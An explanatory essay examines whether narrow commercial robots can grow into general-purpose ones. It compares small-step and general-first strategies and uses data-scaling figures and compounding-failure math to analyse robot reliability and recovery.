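# Can narrow commercial robots lead to general-purpose robots? Partial solutions, bottlenecks and forecasts

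## What a general-purpose robot is and how today's robots work

A general-purpose robot is one that can do most physical jobs an ordinary person can, in places not built for it, without an engineering project for each job. No such robot exists yet. Today's commercial robots are narrow. Each does one job, such as welding car frames, unloading boxes from containers or mowing lawns, and little else. In the last few years, neural networks trained on broad data have widened what robots can do in the laboratory, and a couple of companies have announced plans to put robots into homes. Roboticists disagree about whether narrow robots can lead to general-purpose ones.

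Much of the commercial excitement is about humanoids, robots with roughly human bodies. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the pitch is that a humanoid would take over existing jobs without anyone having to reorganise the work. He concludes that such a robot would have to match people at manipulation, which means handling objects. The definition above is slightly less demanding, because it covers most jobs, whereas humanoids are pitched as able to do any manual task. It also doesn't specify a body shape, so a robot with two arms on a wheeled base would qualify if it could do the work.

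### Three thresholds

Claims about robots often fail to distinguish three achievements, which can be many years apart: doing a task once on camera, doing it reliably enough that someone pays for it, and doing most of the physical jobs people do. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who sets public challenge tasks for humanoids, told Scientific American that it takes a long time to get from a laboratory video to a product one can sell. Waymo's cars were driving on roads in 2009, he said, but he could not buy a ride in one until 2024. Brooks estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years just to become a solid laboratory demonstration.

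A video may also not show who is controlling the robot. Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at a company event in October 2024, but according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026), they were almost certainly teleoperated, meaning that people controlled them directly from a distance. The event therefore provided good evidence about Tesla's hardware but almost none about its software.

*Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues, 2025) ranks robots by commercial viability. For paid work, a robot must first prove reliable and then get through enough work to justify its cost. The research organisation Epoch AI uses a finer scale with five stages, running from early research through two laboratory stages and pilot deployment to production. Epoch AI grades one task at a time, so a robot can reach the top stage and still be narrow. For example, Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that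 picks and stows warehouse items as different as books and bags of sweets, is in the production category, but it works in a zone without people and can hardly move from its spot.

### Conventional automation

Most industrial robots are conventional automation, meaning machines that repeat programmed motions in surroundings arranged for them. On a car factory line that welds body panels into a frame, for example, each arm welds the same joint thousands of times. The arm does not perceive the frame and adjust, so the frame has to arrive in the same position every time. A fence keeps people out because the arm would continue its motion even if someone were in the way.

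Robot arms often cost less than the equipment and engineering needed to put them to work. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that fitting a one-of-a-kind welding line into an existing factory, including the cells, conveyors, control systems, installation and testing, can cost four to six times as much as the robots. For a standardised line, they estimate about 70 percent of the robots' price. A large new assembly line can cost $10 million to $60 million and take years to build, but it can then pay for itself in under two years, which is why car factories often have 400 to 1,000 robots each. This investment makes sense for a company that makes large numbers of nearly identical products. A small workshop whose product changes every month cannot spread the engineering cost over enough units, and a general-purpose robot is supposed to remove that cost.

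### How a learned robot works

Alternatively, a robot can learn its movements from data. A robot foundation model is a neural network trained on broad data to control robots, then usually adapted to particular tasks. The survey *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) includes in its definition that the model should adapt to new tasks, settings and robot bodies with little dedicated engineering or retraining. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains that this is possible because much of the learning can happen before anyone has chosen a task or workplace.

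π0.7, a model from the start-up Physical Intelligence, shows the mechanics. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a loop that runs as follows.

1. The robot collects its inputs. These are images from up to four cameras (one in front, one on each wrist, sometimes one behind), each with up to six earlier frames taken a second apart, and the current positions of its joints.
2. The network receives these together with a text prompt that names the task and the current step, such as "peel vegetables" and "pick up the peeler". A separate image generator can add a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later.
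3. The network, which has about five billion parameters, produces a "chunk" of 50 small movement commands. Most of the parameters sit in a model already trained on images and text. A smaller part of 860 million parameters turns that model's internal activity into motion.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, at 50 commands a second on most of the machines tested. A simple feedback controller drives the joints toward each target.
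5. The network produces a fresh chunk from newer images, and the loop repeats.

So the motors get a new target 50 times a second, but the plan changes only two or three times a second. If a towel slips just after the network issues a chunk, the arm briefly keeps following a plan that doesn't account for the slip.

Roboticists call such a mapping from observations to actions a policy. The basic way to train one is imitation. Write o for the recent observations, C for the prompt and a for the chunk of actions that followed in the recorded data. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to maximise the average, over the whole dataset, of

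log π_θ(a | o, C)

which is the log of the probability that the policy gives to the recorded actions. (π0.7 optimises an approximation to this.) Nothing in the expression depends on whether the task succeeded, so a network trained this way on clumsy data will copy the clumsiness. Ai and colleagues get round this by labelling. People score recorded attempts for quality from 1 to 5 and mark the mistakes, the labels go into the prompt during training, and at run time the prompt always asks for quality 5 and no mistakes. That allows the model to learn even from failures.

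The training data come from teleoperated demonstrations, video of people and simulation. In teleoperated demonstrations, a person steers the robot through the task, which yields images and matching commands but takes an hour of the person's time for every hour of data. Video of people working is much easier to collect but contains no robot commands. π0.7 uses it partly to train the generator that produces the goal pictures. Humanoids now learn to walk in simulation, where engineers run a digital copy of the robot through many attempts and the network learns what keeps it upright. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, reports that researchers are extending simulation to aligning gears, connecting cables and assembling small parts. Docca writes for NVIDIA, which makes the simulation software, so the report is better evidence of what researchers are trying than of how well it works.

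In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error, either in simulation or on a real machine. The robot attempts the task, something scores the attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring actions more likely. The start-up Dyna Robotics trained its model DYNA-1 with a reward model, a network that scores attempts. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that over successive rounds the robot went from needing frequent human help to running for more than 24 hours.

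The model is then adapted to a particular job, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples of that job. For most of Holson's challenge tasks, Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of data per task. Turning a sock inside out took 176 successful examples. Since October 2026, the company's customers have been able to upload data from their own robots, fine-tune a model and run it over the internet. The amount of data needed may be falling quickly. In August 2026, Generalist announced a model that could complete a new task after one human demonstration, and Skild AI soon made a similar announcement for tasks of up to ten minutes. Even collecting nine hours of data is a small engineering project compared with the welding line, but it is still a project, and it prepares the robot for only one task.

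### Why handling objects is harder than walking or dancing

At a Beijing competition in 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, well under the human record, and humanoids performed backflips at that year's Spring Festival Gala. Karol Hausman, co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the newsletter Understanding AI that acrobatics few humans could manage can be much easier for a robot than picking up a drink can. Brian Machado of the company Bracket Bot told the newsletter that this is because when a robot dances, "the floor doesn't do anything." A simulation of dancing needs the robot, the floor and gravity, while a simulation of kitchen work must also include every object in the kitchen and predict how each will respond to a touch.

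Controlling force is part of the difficulty. If a stiff arm writing on a whiteboard misjudges the board's position by a few millimetres, it either crushes the pen or stops short and draws nothing. Engineers have known for over 40 years how to make an arm behave as though a soft spring held the pen, but Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) explains that the classical methods require detailed knowledge of the robot, the surroundings and the task. Learned policies mostly control positions, and the videos and demonstrations used to train them contain little information about force. A slow arm does less damage when it is off target. Boston Dynamics' Atlas moves smoothly when it touches only the floor, but very slowly when it grasps car parts. Scott Kuindersma, who worked on Atlas for years, told the magazine that robots can do plenty of useful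 handling without force control, but that a useful autonomous humanoid needs it.

Objects that change shape are also hard for robots to handle. Unlike a glass, a towel takes a new shape each time a robot lifts it, and the corner the robot needs is often hidden. Placing a corner slightly wrong in one fold can spoil the finished article. Epoch AI points out that moving around requires less precision, since a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Even so, walking is not a solved problem. When Quanta Magazine asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics whether the company's humanoid could handle any stairs or doorway, he answered, "Not reliably."

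### Four measures, and a pile of napkins

Four measures describe how well a robot does a job: success rate, speed, interventions and transfer. No single measure is enough to judge a robot's performance, for example at folding cloth.

In 2025 Dyna set two robot arms to take napkins from a stack, fold each one four times and put it in a bin. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) reports that in a 24-hour run the robot folded more than 850 napkins with a success rate of 99.4 percent, at 60 percent of human speed. That success rate means about five failures. The speed figure is harder to accept. At 850 napkins a day, the robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, which would be 60 percent of human speed only if a person needed a minute for each. Perhaps the company left pauses and retries out of the speed figure.

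Three years earlier, a university system called SpeedFolding folded 30 to 40 crumpled garments an hour with a 93 percent success rate (Michigan Public, 2022). Dyna's robot worked at about the same speed, folding roughly 35 easier items an hour, but it failed less than once in 100 attempts, compared with 7 times for SpeedFolding, and it ran day and night without human help.

The third measure counts interventions, the times a human steps in, on site or remotely, when the robot fails or gets stuck. At a San Francisco laundromat, the start-up Weave has remote staff who correct its folding robots. Physical Intelligence (2026) published Weave's figures for interventions per load of laundry, which fell by half when Weave's own data was included in the model's early training. A robot like this can return a perfectly folded load every time and still need a person on call, so a success rate means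 little without the intervention count.

Transfer is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Dyna's robot transferred to a new place when it folded napkins at a customer's site where it had never trained, but this doesn't show whether it could fold shirts. Epoch AI regards transfer as the main difference between demonstrations and deployment, and advises against assuming it where nobody has shown it.

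All four measures hold only within an operating domain, the set of conditions in which a robot is meant to work. For the napkin robot, that is a stack of cloth napkins in front of two fixed arms. Inside a narrow enough domain, conventional automation usually performs better. Girbau's *Towel Folding Machines* advertises up to 1,200 towels an hour, more than thirty times Dyna's rate. But something has to load the towels, and until recently nobody had automated picking a limp towel out of a heap. Plants that could process 100 tons of textiles a day almost without people still relied on workers to feed the folding machines, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Intelligent robots for commercial laundries* (2023).

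### The question

A robot that folds napkins commercially has passed the second threshold for one task. Some roboticists see it as the beginning of a general-purpose robot. They favour a small-step strategy of selling robots for narrow jobs now and using the money and data from those jobs to widen the range. Others favour a giant-leap strategy of developing general ability in the laboratory first and deploying robots widely once they pass a threshold. Does the small-step strategy lead to general-purpose robots, or only to robots that do narrow jobs very well?

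Whether narrow commercial robots can lead to general-purpose ones depends a good deal on the sub-problems, the separate abilities a useful robot needs, such as grasping, touch, recovery from mistakes, memory over long tasks and safety near people. Roboticists have partial solutions for most of them, methods that work in some conditions, or most of the time, but not reliably enough to run unsupervised. These may be good enough to sell and improve, as the small-step strategy requires. Or one sub-problem may be a bottleneck, limiting the usefulness of the whole robot however good its other abilities are. If so, forecasts based on the fastest-improving abilities will give a date that is too early.

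## The case for growing from narrow paid jobs, and the case against

Evan Beard runs Standard Bots, which makes robot arms for factories and warehouses and trains them on each customer's work. He and the writer Packy McCormick argue at length for the small-step strategy in *Many Small Steps for Robots, One Giant Leap for Mankind* (McCormick and Beard, 2026). They report that customers have more than 300 of the company's robots and that its revenue is running at $24 million a year. Beard gains if people accept the argument, and he admits to the bias.

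### Beard's argument

The argument has five premises.

1. Jobs lie along a continuum of variability, meaning the range of objects, places, instructions and mishaps that a worker has to cope with. At one end, an arm replays a stored motion forever. At the other, someone at McDonald's cooks burgers, then works the till, then cleans. Almost all valuable work lies in between.
2. Robots earn money long before they reach the far end. FANUC, the leading maker of robot arms, takes in about $6 billion a year, and most industrial arms still need everything around them to stay the same.
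3. Learned robots handle variation within their training data but struggle outside it. A robot that has learned to fold shirts can do so on a new table in new lighting, but it can't hang up a jacket. Someone therefore has to collect data for each kind of job.
4. Customers will pay for the collection. The robot does a job imperfectly, people fix its mistakes, and the fixes become training data.
5. Each job makes the neighbouring ones easier, because skills such as grasping and driving screws recur. With enough repetitions, the robots cover most jobs.

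The fourth premise depends on how a company handles errors. A robot that does a task 1,000 times a day with 95 percent success fails 50 times a day, which few factories would tolerate. At Standard Bots, people take control remotely and finish the tasks the robot fails. Beard considers the resulting data the most valuable he gets. A robot drifts into awkward positions that a skilled demonstrator never enters, so ordinary demonstrations don't show how to get out of them. Beard says failures fall to almost nothing within weeks.

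The first four premises could all be true of a company whose robots never become general. An arm that replays stored motions doesn't learn from its work, so FANUC's revenue is evidence of little beyond demand for narrow machines. The argument therefore depends on the fifth premise, and Beard is more cautious about that one, writing only that this is how it seems so far. Even if jobs form a continuum, their difficulty may not increase gradually. If many jobs require a sense of touch that packing boxes doesn't use, ten years of packing boxes won't prepare a robot for them.

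Beard's goal is also slightly more modest than a general-purpose robot as defined above. He endorses Jacob Rintamaki's description of a robot that people can "quickly, cheaply, and easily" set up to do one thing very well. Each job would still need its own project, but if that took ten minutes, few customers would care about the difference.

### When the flywheel starts

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence and a professor at Berkeley, made a related case in September 2025 in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Asked what year robots would be able to do everything, Levine said he preferred to think about when the data flywheel would start. In this loop, deployed robots gather experience that improves them, which leads to more deployment. He argued that the loop can start sooner if a company defines the robot's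 job more narrowly.

Levine thinks household and similar work suits this approach because many mistakes do little harm. Parents might let a child wash the dishes alone, but they wouldn't let a teenager learn to drive alone. A robot that misfolds a shirt can fold it again and learn from the mistake, whereas a driving mistake can kill someone.

Levine also expects a robot and a person together to do much better than either alone, and the person's help also teaches the robot. While developing π0.5, a 2025 model, Physical Intelligence's researchers found that once the robot was good enough, they could improve it just by telling it what to do next, such as putting a cup in the sink. This takes far less work than steering its arms. Levine expects robots to take on larger jobs as they improve, from making a coffee to running the coffee shop.

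Beard puts Physical Intelligence in the giant-leap camp, yet Levine and Beard agree that deployed robots will supply essential data. They differ on how general a model should be before companies deploy it, and on what deployment is for. Beard wants data on the next job, while Levine wants to train a single model that could in principle control any robot.

### Five levels of autonomy

Knuhtsen and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis in July 2025, divided the road to general-purpose robots into five levels.

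| Level | What the robot can do | Where it stood in July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Repeat a scripted motion | Standard in car and electronics factories |
| 1 | Find and pick up objects in varying positions | In use at parcel centres, spreading to other warehouses |
| 2 | Find its way through open, changing places | Early use in inspecting building sites and refineries |
| 3 | Do simple handling jobs that forgive errors | Pilots in kitchens, laundromats, factories and warehouses |
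| 4 | Do delicate work that depends on force | Research |

They call progress "additive" because a robot aimed at one level's tasks can still benefit from abilities developed at another. If that is right, a parcel-sorting company that improves grasping also helps whoever later builds a kitchen robot.

Their own history supports this only in part. Between 2015 and 2022, several companies ran rooms full of robot arms for months to teach them to pick up objects. But the advances that made Levels 2 and 3 possible came mostly from models trained on internet text and images and from walking practice in simulation. Companies that make picking robots then adopted those models. So narrow machines benefited largely from general models, while the small-step strategy depends on narrow machines helping to produce general ones. Knuhtsen and colleagues even write that general-purpose robots "must start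 anew" in learning to see and plan. However, one of the notable grasping datasets of that period held only about 3,000 hours, so this history is weak evidence about what robots could learn from a large modern fleet's data.

### The case for general ability first

Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence argued against starting with narrow jobs in a late 2025 Sequoia Capital interview, *Training General Robots for Any Task*. Hausman pointed out that more than ten years ago, a robot could clean a whole house if a person controlled it remotely. He concluded that the hardware was good enough and the bottleneck was intelligence. A company that designs one machine for one application has to spend some of its effort on other problems. On this view, early deployment is a distraction unless it makes the model more intelligent.

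Advocates of this view also point to language processing, where models trained on broad data beat systems built for separate tasks. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, predicts that robots will follow the same course, through very large-scale imitation and then reinforcement learning in simulation. Levine suggests that breadth might help so much because a model that has learned enough varied behaviours can combine them in ways nobody showed it. Language models can write a recipe in the phonetic alphabet, for instance, although dictionaries use that alphabet only for single words. Physical Intelligence's laundry robot once picked up two T-shirts by accident and, to its developers' surprise, threw the second back into the bin. If robots can do this widely, a company adding jobs one at a time is paying for many examples it doesn't need.

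Beard replies that language models could learn from text on the internet. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that there are about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of usable text, and says that there is no comparable public stock of robot data. Someone has to create that data. Beard concludes that nobody can win through scale without first having robots at work.

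Hausman agrees with much of this. He expects deployment to become the largest source of data, and calls its cost "basically negative" because the robots do valuable work while they record. Physical Intelligence had expected to need about five years before it could deploy a robot commercially, and did it in under two. According to 数智前线's *所有具身智能公司，都在争夺同一个数据闭环* (2026), the Chinese company Spirit AI plans to put tens of millions of robots to work only after its model is general enough to be adapted to a job in minutes. Even so, Spirit AI is already working with BMW and Bosch.

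Nobody has run the two strategies side by side with equal money, so the argument turns on several narrower objections to the small-step view.

### Narrow jobs reward narrow machines

Customers usually buy the cheapest machine that does the job, which favors narrow robots. Beard says a farm asked Standard Bots for robots to take cows' temperatures rectally, inserting the thermometer at a speed the cow will accept. He estimates that this task alone could use a thousand robots in the United States. A humanoid would be a poor choice, because the farmer would pay for legs and general abilities that the job doesn't need. Standard Bots also sometimes compresses its large model into much smaller ones for particular jobs, because they run faster and cost less.

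Beard answers that generality builds up at the company. Standard Bots trains each new robot from a shared base model and feeds lessons from every job back into that model. This is reasonable, but it means a growing list of customers is not enough to show progress. The test is whether each new job needs less data than the last. Beard says adjacent jobs are getting easier but gives no figures.

### The middle band

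Conventional automation has already taken many of the best jobs for a narrow robot. Understanding AI argues that companies have usually automated any single task that could justify great effort. Today's humanoids are therefore deployed on work that varies too much for programmed motions but not so much that learned models fail. A large share of these deployments involve moving fairly rigid objects, turning packages over, packing boxes or folding clothes.

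In May 2026, a robot made by the Chinese company Galbot was taking boxes off shelves in a pharmaceutical warehouse and dropping them into a chute for couriers. Each box took about 40 seconds, though Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast. Whenever the warehouse stocked a new item, the company had to train the robot on it, which it said took five minutes. At that rate, training it on 1,000 new items would take about 83 hours. A warehouse operator might accept having to train the robot on each new item, but a household that acquires new objects every day probably wouldn't.

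Supporters of small steps reply that the band can widen, since its upper edge depends partly on the cost of setting up a job. If automating a task would save $20,000 a year, nobody would spend $500,000 on the set-up, but many companies would spend $5,000. There is some evidence that these costs are falling. *一亿小时,通往物理AI的涌现时刻* (申, 2026) reports that Yao Maoqing, a partner at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, said the first factory installations often took three or four months, while some repeat installations now take one or two weeks. But the repeat installations copy work the robots already do. They make it cheaper to bring the same job to more factories, which is easier than making a new kind of job cheap to set up.

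### Does one job help with the next?

If data from one job didn't help with others, the small-step strategy would produce many separate robots. Sequoia Capital's interviewer raised nearly the same worry with Springenberg. His team's coffee robot had been pressing the ground coffee so hard that it nearly lifted itself off the table, and 30 to 50 human corrections taught it to press gently. The interviewer asked whether this made the robot better at folding boxes. Springenberg said it did not, though the method could be repeated for other tasks. He expected some transfer between tasks with similar motions as the data grew.

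Hausman said that transfer does appear in pretraining, the broad first stage of training, and that more varied data there makes any new task easier to add. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) trained versions of a model on different amounts of robot data, then tested them without further training in conditions outside that data. The success rate rose from 17.1 percent with 300 hours of data to 27.3 percent with 5,000 hours and 44.1 percent with 30,000 hours. The paper also tested a second robot, for which the training data included under two hours on each of six groups of skills. The version trained on the least data failed at all six, while the version trained on the most had some success in five. It succeeded 20 percent of the time at flipping objects, with only 1.2 hours of data on that skill from that robot. Most of that ability must have come from other robots or other skills.

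This is evidence against the idea that robot data is useful only for the job that produced it. But the comparison did not hold computing power equal across the versions, so part of the gain may come from longer training. A 44 percent success rate is also too low for a robot to be sold. And the result concerns a broad collection of skills, so it makes the small-step strategy more plausible for a company with a hundred different jobs than for a company with one.

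### The missing flywheel in language models

Patel said that companies had already deployed language models to enormous numbers of people, but that this had not produced an obvious self-reinforcing cycle in which the models learned every job in the economy. He asked why robots should be different.

Levine answered that language models do have a flywheel, but it relies on developers, who study how their models behave in use and then change them. The hard part is turning experience into a useful training signal automatically. He saw no profound reason why robotics should escape that difficulty, though he thought it had some smaller advantages. A badly folded T-shirt is easy to see, whereas a person may never notice a chatbot's wrong answer, and a person working beside a robot has every reason to help it succeed.

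That works for shirts, but less well for a screw that looks tight and comes loose a month later. Labelling also costs money. For its model π*0.6, Physical Intelligence had people judge whether each attempt at making coffee or assembling a box had succeeded, then used those judgements to train a second network that predicts success. This more than doubled throughput on three tasks. So data from a job can improve a robot's performance at that job. Patel's objection still applies to the stronger claim that a fleet will broaden its own abilities without much human effort.

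### Can video or simulation replace deployment?

The training data may not have to come from robots. The start-up Maxinsights pays ordinary people to wear cameras while they cook, clean and fold clothes, then turns the recordings into training data. According to 钛媒体's *对话Maxinsights*, its annualised revenue grew from $1 million to $250 million in a year. Yao says collecting data without a robot costs about half as much as with one, and less than a third as much in some settings.

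Beard argues that the lack of force data in video is a serious problem, because two surfaces can look identical but behave differently. He cites experiments by Michael Kardas and Ed O'Brien, in which more than 2,200 people watched videos of skills such as juggling and throwing darts. The viewers became more confident but hardly more skilled. But neural networks may not learn as people do, and newer results from robots are stronger evidence. Generalist AI's *GEN-1*, announced in April 2026, describes a model pretrained on more than half a million hours of physical interaction data, none of it from robots. The company then needed about one hour of robot data for each task it demonstrated. On those figures, a company can get most of its data without deploying robots.

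Simulation suits walking better than handling objects, partly because objects are hard to model. Beard points out that training in simulation also needs a goal that a program can score. A program can score how far a robot walks without falling, but nobody has a simple formula for scoring how well it makes a sandwich.

Springenberg describes a robot that was assembling cardboard boxes for chocolates and doing well until a new shipment of flat sheets arrived. The sheets had bad perforations and stuck together, so the robot kept picking up two. A simulator would probably have missed this problem, because its programmer would have supplied one clean sheet at a time. Once somebody has seen the problem, however, a simulator can produce thousands of variations on it, and Beard recommends using simulation this way.

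This objection therefore seriously weakens the version of the small-step argument in which only paid robots can gather enough data. It weakens much less the version in which paid robots reveal failures that nobody thought to record. Yao takes roughly that second position. He wants cheap data collected without robots for breadth, teleoperation for particular tasks, and deployed robots for the final gains in reliability. He doesn't think any of these can replace the others.

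### What 1,000 robots would record

Suppose a company has 1,000 robots that each work 20 hours a day. In a year they would record

1,000 × 20 × 365 = 7.3 million hours.

That is a lot by current standards. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) lists DROID, a well-known public dataset, at about 500 hours from 86 places. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours in November 2025. Spirit AI employs over a thousand people to collect data and is aiming for a million hours in 2026. Yao estimates that robots that work out of the box would require about 100 million hours. According to 董's *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！*, Yao means robots that follow open-ended instructions and succeed at common tasks 70 to 80 percent of the time.

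| Dataset or target | Hours | Time for the fleet to record as many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DROID | 500 | Half an hour |
| *GE-Act 2.0*, largest version | 30,000 | 1.5 days |
| Generalist AI, November 2025 | 270,000 | 2 weeks |
| Generalist AI, April 2026 | Over 500,000 | Just over 3 weeks |
| Spirit AI's target for 2026 | 1 million | 7 weeks |
| Yao's estimate for robots that work out of the box | 100 million | Nearly 14 years |

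The last row deserves little trust. At a panel discussion in 虎嗅网's *具身智能数据竞争转向效率* (2026), Peng Pai of the robot company Coowa said that such totals are often converted from the amount of text used for language models, and that nobody can yet verify or refute them. Gasgoo's *Embodied AI Faces More Than Just a Data Shortage* (2026) also doubts that passing 100 million hours alone would produce general ability.

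The other rows overstate the fleet's advantage, because hours are a poor measure of what a robot can learn. If all 1,000 robots folded napkins at the speed of Dyna's robot, they would fold about 260 million a year, almost all in the same way. Levine notes that even within one recording, each moment closely resembles the one before, so a huge file may hold little information. By contrast, Vedder points out that once duplicate web pages were removed, nearly every new page contained something new. Peng makes the same point about self-driving vehicles, where driving 100 kilometres on an empty road at midday may teach a model almost nothing, while one plastic bag at a busy market junction can expose a disagreement between the vehicle's sensors.

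Laboratory work gives this a rough mathematical form. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a robot's performance with new places and objects followed a power law in the number of different ones it had trained on. Write N for that number. The error in unfamiliar conditions then falls roughly as

error ≈ a × N^(−b)

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the task. Hours do not appear in the formula. If b were 0.5, halving the error would take four times as many places or objects. A fleet that spends a second year in the same warehouse with the same stock leaves N where it was, so its error elsewhere should hardly change. The extra hours may still make the robot more precise at its existing job, which *The Curse of Precision* treats as a largely separate matter.

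Choosing the variety deliberately helps further. In *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planned which combinations of object, position and surroundings to record for tasks such as picking up and opening objects. They report performance gains of more than 45 percent with five to ten times fewer demonstrations than they needed without the plan. Companies rarely have that much control over what they record when their robots work to a paying customer's schedule. At Physical Intelligence, Hausman and Springenberg saw that collecting more data in the same way eventually stopped improving the robots.

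Repetition does have one important use, finding rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 folds, one napkin robot working 20 hours a day will have one about every 14 days, while a fleet of 1,000 will have about 71 a day. The robots can also pool their practice, and Yao says training that took one machine several days now takes minutes with 100 robots learning together.

But if failures provide the most useful data, as Beard believes, robots produce less of it as they improve. If failed attempts last about as long as successful ones, 7.3 million hours contain 365,000 hours of failure at 95 percent success, but only 7,300 at 99.9 percent. A fleet that masters its job therefore mostly stops producing useful new data, and its owner has to find the robots different work to keep collecting it. Standard Bots, whose customers run hundreds of different factories, is better placed to do this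 than a company with the same number of robots all folding napkins.

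## Why a robot that mostly works may be worth little

The small-step strategy needs customers who will pay for robots that still fail sometimes. But a success rate that looks high in a demonstration can be far too low for paying customers, because most jobs have many steps and one failure can spoil the whole job.

### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose a job has n steps and the robot succeeds at each with probability p. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so that what happens at one step doesn't change the odds at the next. The robot then completes the job with probability

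p^n.

Clearing up a kitchen might take 50 steps. A robot that succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time finishes 0.99^50, or 61 percent, of kitchens. At 99.9 percent per step it finishes 95 percent, and at 95 percent per step it finishes only 8 percent.

The division of a task into steps is somewhat arbitrary. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) avoids this problem by assuming a constant chance of failure per minute of work. An agent has a half-life h, the length of task it completes half the time, and it completes a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/h). Ord proposed this for software agents and measured task length by the time a person would need. If a robot followed the same rule and finished half of one-hour tasks, it would finish 80 percent of tasks lasting about 20 minutes, but 99 percent only of tasks lasting under a minute.

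Suzuki, Hori and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Execution*, did a calculation of this kind for a two-armed robot that makes smoothies, using replica fruit and an unpowered blender. In ten trials per action, their best models put a strawberry in the blender three times, a banana or a kiwi six times, and closed the lid seven times. They never failed at the switches. The robot may try each action three times, so if the attempts are independent, an action succeeds with probability

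1 − (1 − p)^3,

which is 66 percent for a strawberry. For a recipe with two strawberries, they estimated that the robot would complete the whole job 34 percent of the time. With six strawberries, the estimate fell to 6 percent. Ten trials per action is very few, so these numbers are rough, and the robot did complete the recipe on camera.

### Recovering from failures

Retrying is the simplest kind of recovery. More generally, if the robot puts right a fraction r of its own failures, each step succeeds with probability

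1 − (1 − p)(1 − r).

A robot that succeeds at 99 percent of steps on the first try and recovers from 90 percent of its failures completes 99.9 percent of steps. Over a 50-step task, recovery raises its chance of finishing from 61 to 95 percent. Halving its first-try failures instead would raise that chance only to 78 percent. The overall failure rate per step is the first-try failure rate multiplied by the share of recoveries that fail, so cutting either by a factor of ten has the same effect. Developers should gain more by working on whichever is easier to improve, which is probably recovery if the robot has never learned it.

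Many robots are in this position because, as Beard points out, ordinary demonstrations don't show how to recover when something goes wrong. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), by the winners of a contest in simulated household tasks, lists this among the main difficulties.

A 90 percent recovery rate is well beyond what several widely used models have managed. In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,178 situations in which simulated robots had gone wrong and tested whether six models could still finish the task. OpenVLA-OFT completed at least 94 percent of tasks in each of four groups under normal conditions, but only 16 to 33 percent after a failure. When a simple retry would have been enough, the models' success rates ranged from 7 to 57 percent. When the failure had left another object in the way, no model exceeded 13 percent in any group.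 The models probably corrected some mistakes during the normal runs, which would leave the harder ones for this test. Even so, nearly perfect scores on a standard test are poor evidence that a robot can recover from failure.

A robot can also fix only the failures it notices, so if it notices 80 percent of them, r cannot exceed 0.8. *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026) analysed 231 failed attempts at simulated tasks. In 79 percent of them, the robot stopped before its time ran out because it reached a limit on planning, gave up or wrongly declared success. Wrongly declaring success is worse than a false alarm. As Suzuki and colleagues point out, a false alarm wastes at most the remaining retries, but after a missed failure the robot carries on with the task, for example by closing the lid of a blender with no strawberry in it. In *Deployment-Time Reliability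 of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), Agia developed monitors that check whether successive plans contradict each other and whether the task has stopped progressing.

After noticing a failure, the robot must also try something different. Suppose ten jars each open in one of two ways, and the robot can't tell which by looking. If each attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, the robot would open a given jar within three attempts 87.5 percent of the time, and all ten jars 26 percent of the time. But if a failed attempt leaves the jar looking the same and the robot has no memory of it, the robot may repeat the same wrong twist forever. Its chance of opening all ten is then 0.5^10, about 0.1 percent, no matter how many retries it gets. *Remember What Changes the Odds* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this limit for policies that always respond to the same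 input in the same way. In the paper's ten-part computer test, a robot that remembered important events succeeded 88 percent of the time, but only 1.7 percent of the time without its records of failed strategies. Real objects usually move a little when a grasp fails, so a real robot would rarely be stuck this completely.

Robots can learn to recover from mistakes, though the size of the gain varies a lot. In *RaC* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, people took over when a robot went wrong and demonstrated how to back out and try again. Policies trained with these demonstrations beat the previous best method on tasks such as hanging shirts and sealing containers, using a tenth of the data. *From Failures to Supervision* (2026) reports that training a robot's planner on failures raised success on long tasks from 0 to 75 percent, but it tested only four such tasks. In the LIBERO tests,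 adding 3,184 recovery demonstrations to the training data raised OpenVLA-OFT's recovery rate by less than five percentage points. The difference may arise because RaC's demonstrations started from mistakes made by the policy being trained.

### When failures come in clusters

The p^n estimate can also be too pessimistic when failures aren't independent. Suppose a robot succeeds at every step in half of all kitchens and at 98 percent of steps in the other half. Its average success rate per step is still 99 percent, but it finishes 68 percent of 50-step jobs instead of the 61 percent that p^n predicts. It finishes every job in the easy kitchens and 36 percent in the others. If the company can tell the kitchens apart in advance, it can sell a reliable robot to half of the market. Restricting a robot to a narrow operating domain has much the same effect, because it keeps the robot in places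 where it is reliable.

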